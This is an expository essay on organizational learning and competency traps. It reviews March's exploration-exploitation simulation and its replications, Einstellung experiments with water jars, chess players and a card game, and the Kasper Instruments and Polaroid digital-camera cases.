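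Rodan found that the best turnover rate in a stable world was only about 1 percent per period, or one departure every two periods. At the best rates, turnover added an average of about 8 percentage points to knowledge in a stable world and 42 in a changing one. Rodan also found that fast socialization gave better results than slow socialization once turnover exceeded about 3 percent in a stable world, or 10 percent in a changing one.

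This is probably because most slow learners leave before they know enough to have any influence. Newcomers lose 94 percent of their initial disagreements with the code in four periods when p₁ is 0.5, but in about 27 periods when p₁ is 0.1. With turnover of 10 percent, the average member stays for only ten periods.

The people who stay benefit when others leave, because the organization's code improves and they learn from it. March expects this to lead individuals to press for permanent posts for themselves and for limits on such posts for everyone else.

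Rodan also let members experiment by replacing a belief with a random one. In a changing world, this sustained learning only if members could experiment on any belief. Average knowledge stayed below 0.10 when they could experiment only where the code contained no belief, and reached about 0.12 when they could experiment only where they themselves had no opinion. Both restrictions prevented members from testing the beliefs that most needed it, which were those everyone had once correctly accepted.

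### Competing to finish first

In his second model, March examines whether learning always improves an organization's chance of finishing first among competitors. Each organization's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution, and learning can change both the average and the spread. Against a single rival, only the average matters. As the number of rivals grows, the spread matters more, because the winner will probably have had an exceptionally good draw. Suppose every rival has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and learning raises an organization's average to 0.5 but halves its standard deviation. It beats a single rival about two times in three. Against 100 rivals, it finishes first less than once in a thousand contests, although it would have won about one in 101 had it learned nothing. Knowledge that makes performance more reliable can therefore reduce an organization's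 chance of finishing first. Reliability does help an organization that mainly wants to avoid finishing last.

### Does the model show a need for balance?

March argues that organizations need a balance of exploration and exploitation. In *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018) object that the published results on fast and slow learners do not support this claim. In those results, more slow learners always meant more knowledge, so the model seems to imply that organizations should explore as much as possible.

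Chanda and colleagues rebuilt the model from March's description, ran it 10,000 times for each setting, and found a case where the advice to favor slow learners reverses. They replaced 15 percent of each member's initial beliefs with wrong answers. An organization with about seven-eighths slow learners then ended up right on about 17 percent of dimensions, while one with the same share of fast learners ended up right on about 35 percent. The two did equally well when roughly 10 percent of beliefs were replaced. According to Chanda and colleagues, the code was wrong on 84 percent of dimensions after only two periods, and the longer slow learners were exposed to it, the more of their own correct beliefs they lost.

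Both organizations ended up with less knowledge than a coin toss on each dimension would have given them, so fast learning only reduced the loss. The reversal may also depend on how the model scores beliefs. Chanda and colleagues count right beliefs and ignore wrong ones. A neutral code has no right beliefs, so nearly every member outscores it at the start, and it adopts the majority view of a badly informed workforce. Under Rodan's scoring, wrong beliefs count against a member, and only about one in seven of these members would outscore a neutral code. The code would begin by learning from people who were right more often than wrong, and slow learning might well beat fast learning again.

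The objection is fair for the socialization results, but March's turnover results do show a balance. When socialization is fast, moderate turnover works better than either none or a great deal. The equilibrium results also don't account for time. Slow learners take longer to reach agreement, and if p₁ were zero, members would never learn anything from the code. An organization that had to act by the twentieth period would benefit from having some fast learners.

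March's program includes steps that his article does not mention and that conflict with its assumptions, as Chanda and colleagues found when they saw the code after building their own version. Leaving these steps out changed the numbers only slightly. *Replicating agent-based models* (Chanda and Miller, 2019) examines the discrepancies between the article and the program. *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary* (Chanda, 2021) argues that the best check on a simulation is to write a new program from the published description, without looking at the original, and compare the graphs. Someone who reads the original program first is likely to copy how it implements an ambiguous sentence without noticing the ambiguity. A program written from the description alone reproduces March's main results on socialization.

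### Networks and moving targets

Most researchers who cite March's 1991 paper have used its vocabulary rather than its model. In *Revisiting James March (1991)*, Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018) analyzed 3,949 articles that cite March's paper and concluded that few scholars had extended the simulation.

*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2010) removed the code from March's model and had members learn directly from one another in partly isolated groups. According to Chanda and colleagues' summary, organizations did best with a moderate number of links between groups. Presumably, too many links can let one group's early mistake spread to all the others, and too few can keep a good idea where it began. Chanda and colleagues also describe a 2007 model by Lazer and Friedman in which efficient communication improved results on complex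 problems in the short run and worsened them later. Because that model uses different rules, its agreement with Fang, Lee and Schilling's result is better evidence than repeated runs of either model would be.

Other work challenges the idea that a changing world calls for more exploration. In *Chasing a Moving Target*, Posen and Levinthal (2012) point out that change also makes new knowledge go out of date, which can reduce the reward for acquiring it. In their model, one decision-maker chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. An even split between exploring and exploiting worked best when the odds were stable, but the best mix eventually shifted toward exploitation as the odds changed faster. *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments* (2015) similarly finds that frequent changes in the environment's direction undermine the value of exploration.

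LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, identify two weaknesses in Posen and Levinthal's analysis: the decision-maker keeps learning from outdated evidence, and the simulation stops before the long-run pattern appears. Chanda and colleagues, using March's kind of model, found that having mostly slow learners was still better at every rate of change they tried, provided the members' initial knowledge was no worse than in March's version. They attribute the disagreement to the number of people involved, since an organization of 50 can draw on knowledge scattered among its members and a lone gambler can't.

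The closest recent work, *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026), is a new model rather than a replication. It simulates firms that can copy a successful neighbor or choose from a catalog of practices common among high performers. The catalog did not help firms that adopted practices without checking whether they fit. Checking helped more as a firm's choices became more interdependent, and most of the gain came from comparing about eight candidates. On the smallest problems, evaluating pieces of one or more neighbors' practices was the best method in 31 percent of cases, but on larger problems this fell to 6 to 8 percent because neighbors offered too few alternatives. An organization that wants to learn from others' experience with a better routine therefore needs some ability of its own to judge what it is copying.

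### What the simulation can establish

March's simulation can show that certain rules lead to certain results, which is useful when the results are surprising. Each simulated member sensibly learns from a code that is usually better informed than they are, but the organization may still lose touch with reality. If the rules are accurate, good training and loyal staff are not enough to keep an organization well informed.

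The simulation cannot show how common this is, or how many people an organization should replace. A period has no fixed length, so the average stay of ten periods implied by 10 percent turnover could be ten months or ten years. March claimed only that the models "suggest some of the considerations involved in thinking about choices" between exploration and exploitation. Field studies are needed to test whether real firms do better with a balance of the two.

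Some of the assumptions also favor turnover. The code keeps what it has learned from members who leave, and newcomers cost nothing to train. In an organization that depends on skills nobody has written down, replacing a tenth of the staff would probably do more harm than it does in the model. The model also assumes that the organization can tell which members are better informed. Judging by Rodan's tests, this assumption matters at least as much. When Rodan used length of service alone to choose which members shaped the code, the organization learned nothing, even in a stable world. Slow learners and newcomers can correct an organization only if it has some way of finding out that they are right.

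## Experiments in which a familiar method hides a better one

Someone in an organization has to notice a better method before anyone can argue for it. In the Einstellung effect, named after a German word for attitude or mental set, a familiar solution keeps people from noticing a better one.

### Water jars

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiment in 1942. Participants had to work out how to measure an exact amount of water using three unmarked jars. In one practice problem, jars A, B and C held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. This method, B − A − 2C, solved all five practice problems. Luchins then gave participants two other kinds of problem.

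| Jars A, B, C | Target | Long formula | Short solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 6 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 6 = 18 | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | Fails (gives 42) | 28 − 3 = 25 |

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80 percent of participants used the long formula on the two problems that could be solved either way, and 64 percent failed the last problem. In a control group that skipped the practice problems, only 5 percent failed it.

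The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of blindness than it looks. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that someone who knows the formula can apply it in seconds and would probably take longer to look for a short cut. Using the formula is then reasonable. The last problem is better evidence, because the formula gives the wrong answer there and most people still missed a simple subtraction.

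That second result has held up less well. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave 81 American undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short solution on both problems that allowed it | Solved the problem that defeats the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
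| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, everyone who did five practice problems, the number Luchins used, solved the last problem. Only the students who had done forty, about fourteen people, failed at anything like the rate Luchins reported. Luchins had also said, without systematic evidence, that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but Crooks and McNeil found that it made a large difference. Practice also made the students faster: the final practice problem took an average of 32 seconds for those who did only one and 18 seconds for those who did forty. So the repetition that improved their skill with the formula also made them less likely to find a solution without it, which is how the competency trap and the law of the instrument would reinforce each other.

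*同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Tohoku University paper on changes in one science faculty's students over fifteen years, reports a similar effect of practice. It compares groups that did no, two or four practice problems. In all four years tested, groups with more practice used the short solution less often. In 2003, 43 percent of unpractised students used it on both test problems, against 3 percent of those who had done four practice problems. But 69 percent of unpractised students had done so in 1988, so many people miss the short solution for reasons unrelated to practice.

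Luchins and Edith Luchins spent years trying to prevent the effect. In 1950 they gave people real jars and water, but Shulman reports that this had little success. In *Two text-based interventions on rigid problem solving in the water jugs test* (2013), Wind tested two reading passages as a remedy on 76 participants and found no significant improvement.

### Chess masters

Five arithmetic problems are too few to make anyone an expert. Chess offers a better test of expertise because players have ratings that measure their strength, with an average of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 200.

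In their first experiment, Bilalić and colleagues showed 34 strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every good player knows, in which White sacrifices the queen so that a black piece blocks the king's escape. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that only the three-move win remained. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position.

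| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win with both available | Found it with only the short win available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

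Bilalić and colleagues measure the effect by comparing distracted players with weaker players who do equally badly without the distraction. Masters given a position that contained the smothered mate did about as well as class B players given one that did not. Class B players are three standard deviations weaker than masters and would have almost no chance against them in an ordinary game.

The equal scores of candidate masters and class C players prove little, since two groups that both score zero could still differ a great deal. A second experiment, in which players were asked only for the best move in four positions of this kind, gives firmer figures. International masters and grandmasters found it 92 percent of the time, masters 69 percent and candidate masters 35 percent. Without the distraction, players in classes A, B and C found it 91, 66 and 47 percent of the time, so the gap was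 again about three standard deviations.

Twelve other strong players, who knew both solutions to the first position, predicted that 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters would find the shorter one. Only 18 percent of masters and no candidate masters did. Someone who knows the better method may therefore underestimate how hard it is for colleagues to find.

Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed typically searched for eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who succeeded, so lack of effort does not explain the failures.

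Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eye movements of candidate masters to find out what they were doing in that time. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. Players who saw only the second position divided their attention evenly at first and turned to the important squares shortly before announcing the answer. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, an article for general readers, report that one player, when told that the first position had contained the same short win, replied, "No, it is impossible."

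The distraction also continued after its cause was gone. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić and colleagues report that players who had already struggled with the first position needed 78 seconds to find the win in the second, compared with 37 seconds for players of similar strength who had not seen the first.

These results cast some doubt on Levinthal and March's suggestion that a rapid rise in aspirations can break the success trap. The chess players had a demanding target, to find the shortest win, but they searched for it among the pieces they had already been looking at.

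A familiar method is most likely to hide a better one when it works fairly well, because people abandon it more readily when it plainly fails. *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) tested 17 experts and 17 novices on positions where the familiar move was either good but second best, or a blunder. When the move was good, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Levitt and March assume that organizations respond to failure in much the same way.

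Bilalić and McLeod go much further and treat the Einstellung effect as the basis of many other biases, including those of jurors and of doctors who accept a previous doctor's diagnosis. This is a reasonable guess, but eye movements recorded from a few chess players cannot establish it. In their own review, they leave it to future research to determine whether the mechanism is the same.

### Whether more expertise helps

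All six grandmasters found the short win in the first experiment. They too noticed the smothered mate first, but they typically needed only seven more seconds to find the shorter win. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that greater expertise makes people more flexible.

In their third experiment, which was harder, twelve specialists in one line of play looked at three positions in turn. A standard plan was correct in the first. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan no longer worked. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, and the plan worked again. All twelve solved the first two positions. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players thought of the right plan but rejected it because they had learned that it fails when the bishop is there, so an expert's knowledge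 of when a method does not apply can also go out of date.

So the strongest players were considerably less susceptible, but not immune, probably in large part because they knew the better solution well. In the second experiment, international masters and grandmasters often saw the best move at once, without noticing the familiar one. On the three positions where researchers could compare the groups, those who did not see the best move at once still found it later in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

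This helps reconcile the results for the grandmasters and the water-jar students. The students became less flexible after repeating one formula, whereas the grandmasters had met a wide variety of positions, including ones that called for the less familiar solution. An organization that keeps doing the same work gains experience like the students', however long it has been in business.

Retraining can create a new fixation. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 1990 chess experiment in which Pertti Saariluoma gave twelve players a position that allowed the smothered mate and two shorter wins. Ten of the players missed both shorter wins. Half the players then practised one of the shorter wins, and half practised the other. When they saw the original position again, each group found the win it had practised and missed the other shorter win.

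The evidence is less clear on whether expertise hurts people when the task itself changes. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg altered the rules of bridge and found that experts had more trouble than novices in adapting to deep changes, though the experts still played better overall. In 1995 Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt found that bartenders and waitresses were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted glass, but a more controlled replication two years later found the opposite. Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies test experts outside their own field, since bridge with new rules is a new game. That is a fair objection to using the studies as evidence about expertise in chess. But an organization whose problem has changed is in much the same position as the bridge players, so the chess results offer it little reassurance.

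### A card game for two

A chess player who notices a better move can play it, but an organizational routine usually involves several people, and one person may be unable to change it alone. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, studied such routines with a card game called Target the Two.

The game uses the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each of the two players holds one card, hidden from the other. The remaining four lie on the table, two face up and two face down, and one of the face-up cards is in a position called the target. The players must get the two of hearts there, taking turns and without talking. Either can swap their card for any of the other three on the table, but one player can replace the target card only with a card of the same color, and the other only with a card of the same number.

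Suppose the four of clubs is on the target. There are two main ways to finish:

- The number player puts down the four of hearts, and the color player replaces it with the two of hearts.
- The color player puts down the two of clubs, and the number player replaces it with the two of hearts.

Which way is better depends on the deal. If the color player holds the two of clubs and the number player holds the two of hearts, the second way takes two swaps. The first takes at least four, because the number player must pick up the four of hearts and get the two of hearts to the color player by way of the table.

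Cohen and Bacdayan found that pairs of players developed interlocking patterns of play much like organizational routines. They argue that each player stores part of the routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which is largely automatic and hard to put into words. This would make a routine difficult to correct by discussion, since nobody can describe all of it. They also warn that routines can hamper performance when people automatically use them in unsuitable situations.

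Massimo Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo tested this in 1997. They trained one group of card players on deals that favored one strategy and another group on deals that favored a second. Both groups then played the same sequence of deals. Each group still used the strategy it had trained on more often, and some players in both groups used theirs on every hand, even where it worked badly. This is close to what the organizational theory predicts, since the two groups handled identical problems differently because of the problems they had already solved.

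The players may still have seen the alternative. A player who sees the better strategy might avoid it for fear that a silent partner will follow the usual one, since a mismatch could lose more than the better strategy gains. In *Cognitive traps in individual and organizational behavior*, Bonini and Egidi (1999) ask whether organizations fall into traps because their individual members do. This question is hard to answer with the two-player game, because habit and caution about a partner lead to the same moves.

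Egidi, Attanasi and Manzoni (2023) removed the partner by having people play 32 hands of a one-player version. In the second half, several players still used the familiar strategy when it was not the best one, so habit is at least part of the explanation. Experts and non-experts both did this, which is less encouraging than the chess results. Non-experts did better by sticking to a routine, since those who tried to be creative were slower and missed the best strategy on several hands. Creative experts were also slower than experts who followed a routine, but they needed fewer moves.

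### From minutes to years

None of these experiments tests the central claim about competency traps, that a better method gives worse results until people have practised it. In the water-jar problems, for example, the short solution works the first time. The experiments do support the claim that familiarity affects what people notice, and the card game is evidence that groups can also apply a shared habit to tasks it does not suit. Hotaling and colleagues ran games in which skills improve, which are closer to the competency trap.

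A better method is easier to find in these experiments than in an organization. Each problem was designed to have a better solution, and an instruction to find the shortest win strongly hints that one may exist. Feedback is also quick. A student who applies the formula to the last water-jar problem gets 42 when the target is 25, and immediately knows that something is wrong. An organization may have no such check, and it has no experimenter who can reveal what it has missed by changing the problem, as moving a bishop did in the chess experiment.

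In other respects, the laboratory makes a better method harder to find. The chess players gave up after a few seconds, while an organization can take months over a decision, and more time does seem to help. Shulman reports that Luchins found people more likely to keep using the long method under time pressure, and that Milton Rokeach found fewer rigid solutions when people had longer to think.

An organization also has more than one person looking for a solution. If each master has an 18 percent chance of finding the short win, and four of them work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 55 percent. The others could then check it quickly. But people who have trained together tend to miss the same things, so the real chance would probably be lower. Many organizational problems also have no answer that colleagues can check so easily. Adding more candidate masters might not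 help, since none of the eleven found the short win.

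## Chip-equipment makers and Polaroid

Companies can miss a better method even when they have years to look for it. In the 1970s, engineers at Kasper Instruments, which made equipment for printing circuits on chips, examined a rival's better machine and took it for a copy of their own. Polaroid, the instant-camera maker, made its mistake at a later stage. Its researchers had a working digital camera by 1993, but senior managers held it back because it would not sell film.

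### Parts and the links between them

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains Kasper's mistake by distinguishing between component and architectural knowledge. Component knowledge is what a firm knows about each part of its product and the principle on which the part works. Architectural knowledge is what it knows about how the parts work together. A ceiling-fan maker needs to understand motors and blades, and also how the motor, blades and housing affect one another. An innovation can make either kind of knowledge out of date.

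| | Links between parts stay the same | Links between parts change |
|---|---|---|
| Principles behind the parts stay the same | Incremental: a better fan blade | Architectural: a portable fan |
| Principles behind the parts change | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analog one | Radical: central air conditioning |

The fan company would notice at once that it did not understand air conditioning. A portable fan is more deceptive because its motor, blade and control system are much like the ones the company already makes. But the motor now sits in the room with the blade, and the weight of the housing affects how well the blade performs. The company may think it understands the portable fan when it understands only the parts.

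Architectural knowledge is easy to overlook because engineers stop discussing it once an industry settles on a standard design. It survives in who talks to whom, what information people ignore, and where they look first when something goes wrong. The motor and blade designers might meet every week because somebody once found that motors and blades affect each other. Once the control designers learn that they need to know the motor's power but not what it is made of, they stop asking about materials. These habits save a lot of time, but when the design changes, the same people keep holding the same meetings, which may no longer cover the right things.

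In the 1970s, one carmaker discovered how much of its knowledge was of this kind. Its engineers used their normal method to design a hood in a new, stronger steel that allowed thinner panels, and in tests the hood vibrated with the engine. The method had always worked with ordinary steel, but nobody knew quite why.

### Kasper and the Canon machine

Kasper made machines called photolithographic aligners. A chip manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and the aligner shines light onto it through a patterned mask. The manufacturer then strips away the exposed chemical, which leaves the pattern on the wafer. It may repeat this up to twenty times for one chip, and each layer has to line up with the one before.

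The earliest commercial machines, contact aligners, pressed the mask against the wafer. This gave a sharp image but could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners, which appeared in 1973, held the mask a small distance away. Light spread slightly in the gap, so the machine could not print patterns as fine, but it spoiled fewer wafers. Later machines projected an image of the mask onto the wafer. Scanners did this with mirrors, and steppers used a lens to print the pattern on one patch of the wafer at a time.

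Henderson and Clark calculated each firm's share of each generation's total inflation-adjusted sales between 1962 and 1986. The table gives the percentages for the leading firms.

| Firm | Contact | Proximity | Scanners | First steppers | Second steppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobilt | 44 | – | under 1 | – | – |
| Kasper | 17 | 8 | – | 7 | – |
| Canon | – | 67 | 21 | 9 | – |
| Perkin-Elmer | – | – | 78 | 10 | under 1 |
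| GCA | – | – | – | 55 | 12 |
| Nikon | – | – | – | – | 70 |

A different firm led each generation. According to Henderson and Clark, the established firm nearly always invested heavily in the next generation but had very little success with it. The last column is provisional because second-generation steppers were still new in 1986.

Kasper began in 1968 and by 1973 supplied about half the market for contact aligners. In those five years, its engineers reduced the smallest pattern their machines could print from fifteen microns to five (a micron is a thousandth of a millimeter). In 1973 they also introduced the first contact aligner with a proximity mode. Nearly half the machines Kasper sold from 1974 onward had this feature, but customers rarely used it because it did not work well. Kasper's sales fell steadily until it left the industry in 1981.

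The problem was the mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer. In a contact aligner, it only has to separate the two while the operator lines them up. They touch during exposure, which keeps them parallel, so the mechanism's precision hardly matters. In a proximity aligner they never touch, so the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer. How well it works depends as much on how it fits into the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper's engineers thought of the new machine as a contact aligner with an extra feature, and they modified the old mechanism only slightly before putting the machine on sale.

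Customers complained that the patterns were out of line. This can happen because the gap is wrong or because the wafer was distorted during processing. With contact aligners, Kasper had found that processing was the main cause, so it blamed processing again and spent very little time on the gap mechanism.

A hypothetical example shows how a sensible rule can fail in this way. Suppose that with contact aligners, processing spoils nine wafers in a thousand and the gap mechanism spoils one. A rule of blaming processing for spoiled wafers is then right nine times out of ten. If the gap mechanism spoils twenty in a thousand in proximity mode and processing still spoils nine, the same rule is wrong more than two times in three. Someone would have to measure the gap to find this out, but anyone following the rule has a reason not to. When customers reported a failure, Kasper looked for the cause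 in the wrong place.

When Canon released a proximity aligner, a team at Kasper examined it and called it "merely a copy" of a Kasper machine. Canon's machine had the same parts and did the same job, but Canon had redesigned the gap mechanism and the way it worked with the other parts. The Kasper team judged the machine by the criteria it used for its own, which came from its experience with contact aligners. It did not think the gap mechanism was important, so it missed the redesign.

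The firms that led later generations made similar mistakes. Perkin-Elmer's engineers compared their scanners with the new steppers and accurately forecast how each component would improve, but they did not foresee how better lenses and better light-sensitive chemicals would combine to give the stepper a decisive advantage. GCA, which overtook Perkin-Elmer, at first called Nikon's stepper a copy too. It later recognized the threat but could not match the machine. GCA had organized its engineers by component, and few were responsible for how the components interacted, so they could improve each part without working out why Nikon's machine was better. GCA's failure to match Nikon is closer to a competency trap than Kasper's difficulty was, because GCA knew a better design existed but lacked the skill to produce it.

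### How strong the evidence is

Henderson and Clark collected data on every product-development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. They interviewed more than a hundred people and asked those who knew each firm to correct its written history. The work was careful, but the interviews took place in 1987 and 1988, more than ten years after Kasper launched its machine. People who knew that Canon had won may have remembered a colleague's foolish remark better than the reasonable doubts people had at the time.

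Kasper also struggled to design an accurate automatic alignment system and to run a high-volume factory, and it changed its top managers several times in the late 1970s. Perkin-Elmer started selling scanners in 1974 and quickly became the largest firm in the industry, before Canon's proximity aligner came into general use. Kasper was therefore probably losing customers to a different kind of machine as well.

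The table is fairly good evidence that leadership was not much of an advantage. If leaders normally had an even chance of staying ahead, the old leader would lose its place four times in a row only 6 percent of the time. But the table doesn't show that leadership was a handicap, because the same run of losses would occur 48 percent of the time if six firms had an equal chance of leading each new generation. The argument that it was a handicap depends on what happened inside the firms.

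Economists have another explanation for why leading firms lose to newcomers. Suppose a new machine would earn 100 but take 60 away from an established firm's existing products. The machine is worth only 40 to that firm but 100 to a newcomer, so the newcomer has more reason to invest. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, tested this idea in the aligner industry. As the theory predicts, established firms invested more than newcomers in small improvements. But when they pursued radical innovations, their research was significantly less productive than that of newcomers. Fear of undercutting their own products might explain why established firms spent too little, but it does not easily explain why their research was less productive. It could still have played some part if firms kept their best engineers on the old machines.

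Long experience also led people in this industry to underestimate the old technology. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, describes how experts had been predicting the end of optical lithography, which prints with light, since 1977. They relied on a standard formula:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the lens, the light-sensitive chemical and other factors. The experts took k to be 1. They thought the aperture could not go much above 0.167, because a larger lens would leave too little margin for error in focusing. They also doubted that anyone could use wavelengths much below 0.24 microns. Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a limit of about 1.44 microns. They expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

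The formula was right, but its inputs changed. Lens makers more than doubled the aperture, chip manufacturers learned to work with a smaller margin for error, and k fell to 0.8 in production. With an aperture of 0.43, light of the same wavelength can print features of about 0.45 microns. By 1994 IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, but optical machines still dominated the industry. Henderson argues that the experts had mistaken the current performance of lenses and chemicals for permanent limits. A firm that believed them would have abandoned a routine with most of its potential left.

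### Polaroid's digital camera

Polaroid easily recognized that photography was about to change. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied its response to digital imaging to find out how managers' beliefs affect a firm's ability to adapt. Two beliefs mattered most. Polaroid's managers believed that long-term research led to great products, which would create their own markets. The SX-70 camera, launched in 1972, had taken eight and a half years and $500 million to develop, according to *Polaroid*, Davies's MIT lecture on the study. The managers also believed that the money in photography came from film. Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost and earned its profit on the film.

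Polaroid's belief in research helped its digital project. The company set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. Digital imaging received more than 40 percent of research and development spending by 1989 and 66 percent by 1996. In 1993 the company's director of corporate communications told The Christian Science Monitor that photography made up 95 percent of the business and that its share would fall to "not much more than 50 percent" over the next decade (*Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff*).

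The group began with a digital instant camera that would print its own pictures. Gavetti, who retells the story in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, says that neither image capture nor printing was good enough yet. The group turned to a camera without a printer, and by 1993 it had a working one-megapixel prototype for the consumer market, arguably the first of its kind. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000* dates the prototype to 1992. Polaroid announced the finished camera, the PDC-2000, in March 1996. It won a European prize for best digital product of the year, but it cost between $3,000 and $5,000 and was by then a professional camera.

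Digitalkameramuseum attributes the delay partly to management. According to Gavetti, the managers objected that a digital camera uses no film, so it did not fit the way Polaroid made money. The digital group thought this did not matter because digital cameras were the future of photography, but senior managers overruled the group and moved it to a digital X-ray machine, which failed. Boston Magazine's *Losing Focus* (2006) reports that Polaroid spent $300 million on a factory to make dry film for its medical X-ray business, so this product at least seemed likely to sell film.

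The managers' reasoning was understandable. Boston Magazine reports that the gross profit on film was more than 60 percent, and that owners typically bought five packs in the first year after buying a camera and two and a half in the second. Suppose Polaroid lost $10 on each instant camera and made $5 on each pack. It would earn $27.50 from a typical customer over two years. A digital camera with a $20 profit would then look like a poor product, although it would earn $30 more than the instant camera at the time of sale.

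Whether the digital camera was a poor product depends on what the customer would have bought otherwise. If the choice is between two Polaroid cameras, the company is better off selling the one that uses film. If the customer is going to buy a digital camera anyway, Polaroid earns $20 by selling it and nothing if a competitor does. The managers compared digital cameras with a film business they expected to continue, even as the company was telling reporters that photography would shrink to about half of its sales.

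By 1997 digital imaging had lost between $120 million and $130 million, according to Davies, and more than 90 percent of Polaroid's revenue still came from established products. Polaroid employed the kind of well-informed dissenters that the organization in March's simulation learns from. But it used profits to judge who was well informed, and since most of the profit came from film, the digital group always seemed wrong.

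### Failing to see and failing to value

Kasper's engineers did not know there was a new problem to solve. Polaroid's researchers did know and made good progress on it, but their managers judged the result by the old measure of success. Kasper is therefore mainly an example of the law of the instrument. Polaroid fits the competency trap better if its way of making money counts as a routine, as it does under Levitt and March's definition, which includes beliefs. The company had decades of practice selling film but had been losing money on cameras since 1976, so it had little experience of making a profit from them, and it missed a chance to gain some each year it held back the digital camera.

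Polaroid doesn't fit neatly into the simplest version of the success trap, because it was exploring a new technology and spent two-thirds of its research money on it. However, it explored only in the laboratory. Someone who looked only at its research budget would have thought the company well prepared.

The two companies also needed different kinds of help. More research money would have helped Kasper little unless someone had first told its engineers to look at the gap mechanism, as a customer who had used both machines might have done. Polaroid needed a senior manager willing to judge a camera by its own earnings, apart from film sales. A higher profit target might have made matters worse, because selling film was the quickest way to meet it.

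### Other reasons for Polaroid's failure

Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, classes both studies as cognitive, rather than economic or organizational, explanations of why established firms fail. Polaroid's research budget alone shows that the company anticipated digital photography. Yet when it went bankrupt in October 2001, press reports blamed only its failure to anticipate and adapt to the technology, according to *The Polaroid Promise*, a paper based on archives and interviews with former employees.

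Digital photography had also probably not done enough damage by then to bankrupt anyone. Boston Magazine puts worldwide sales in 2000 at about 11 million digital cameras, 14 million instant cameras and more than 60 million conventional ones, which makes digital cameras about one in eight of the total. Polaroid sold more cameras that year than ever before. It had been losing film customers since the 1980s, but mainly to cheap 35-millimeter cameras and one-hour photo shops.

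Debt was a more immediate problem. In 1988 Polaroid borrowed heavily to fight off a takeover bid by Shamrock Holdings, and its debt rose from $225 million to $830 million. In 1991 Kodak paid it $925 million for infringing its patents. Polaroid spent most of this on its X-ray business and a new instant camera, the Captiva. It priced the Captiva at $120, although market research had shown that the camera would not sell for more than $60. A company spokesman also blamed the collapse of its profitable Russian market and the economic slowdown that began in 2000 for the company's troubles. Some of this was bad luck, and some was bad management that any company might suffer from, although ignoring market research fits the belief that great products create their own markets.

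The managers may even have been right about digital cameras. Polaroid later put its name on a cheap range that became a best-seller in stores such as Wal-Mart, but the profit on each camera was so small that it hardly helped. Polaroid may have arrived too late, after years in which it could have built a reputation and reduced its costs, or there may never have been much money in digital cameras for a company like Polaroid. The history of one firm is not enough to show which is true. Tripsas and Gavetti explain well why Polaroid brought its camera out so late, but that is not enough to explain the bankruptcy.

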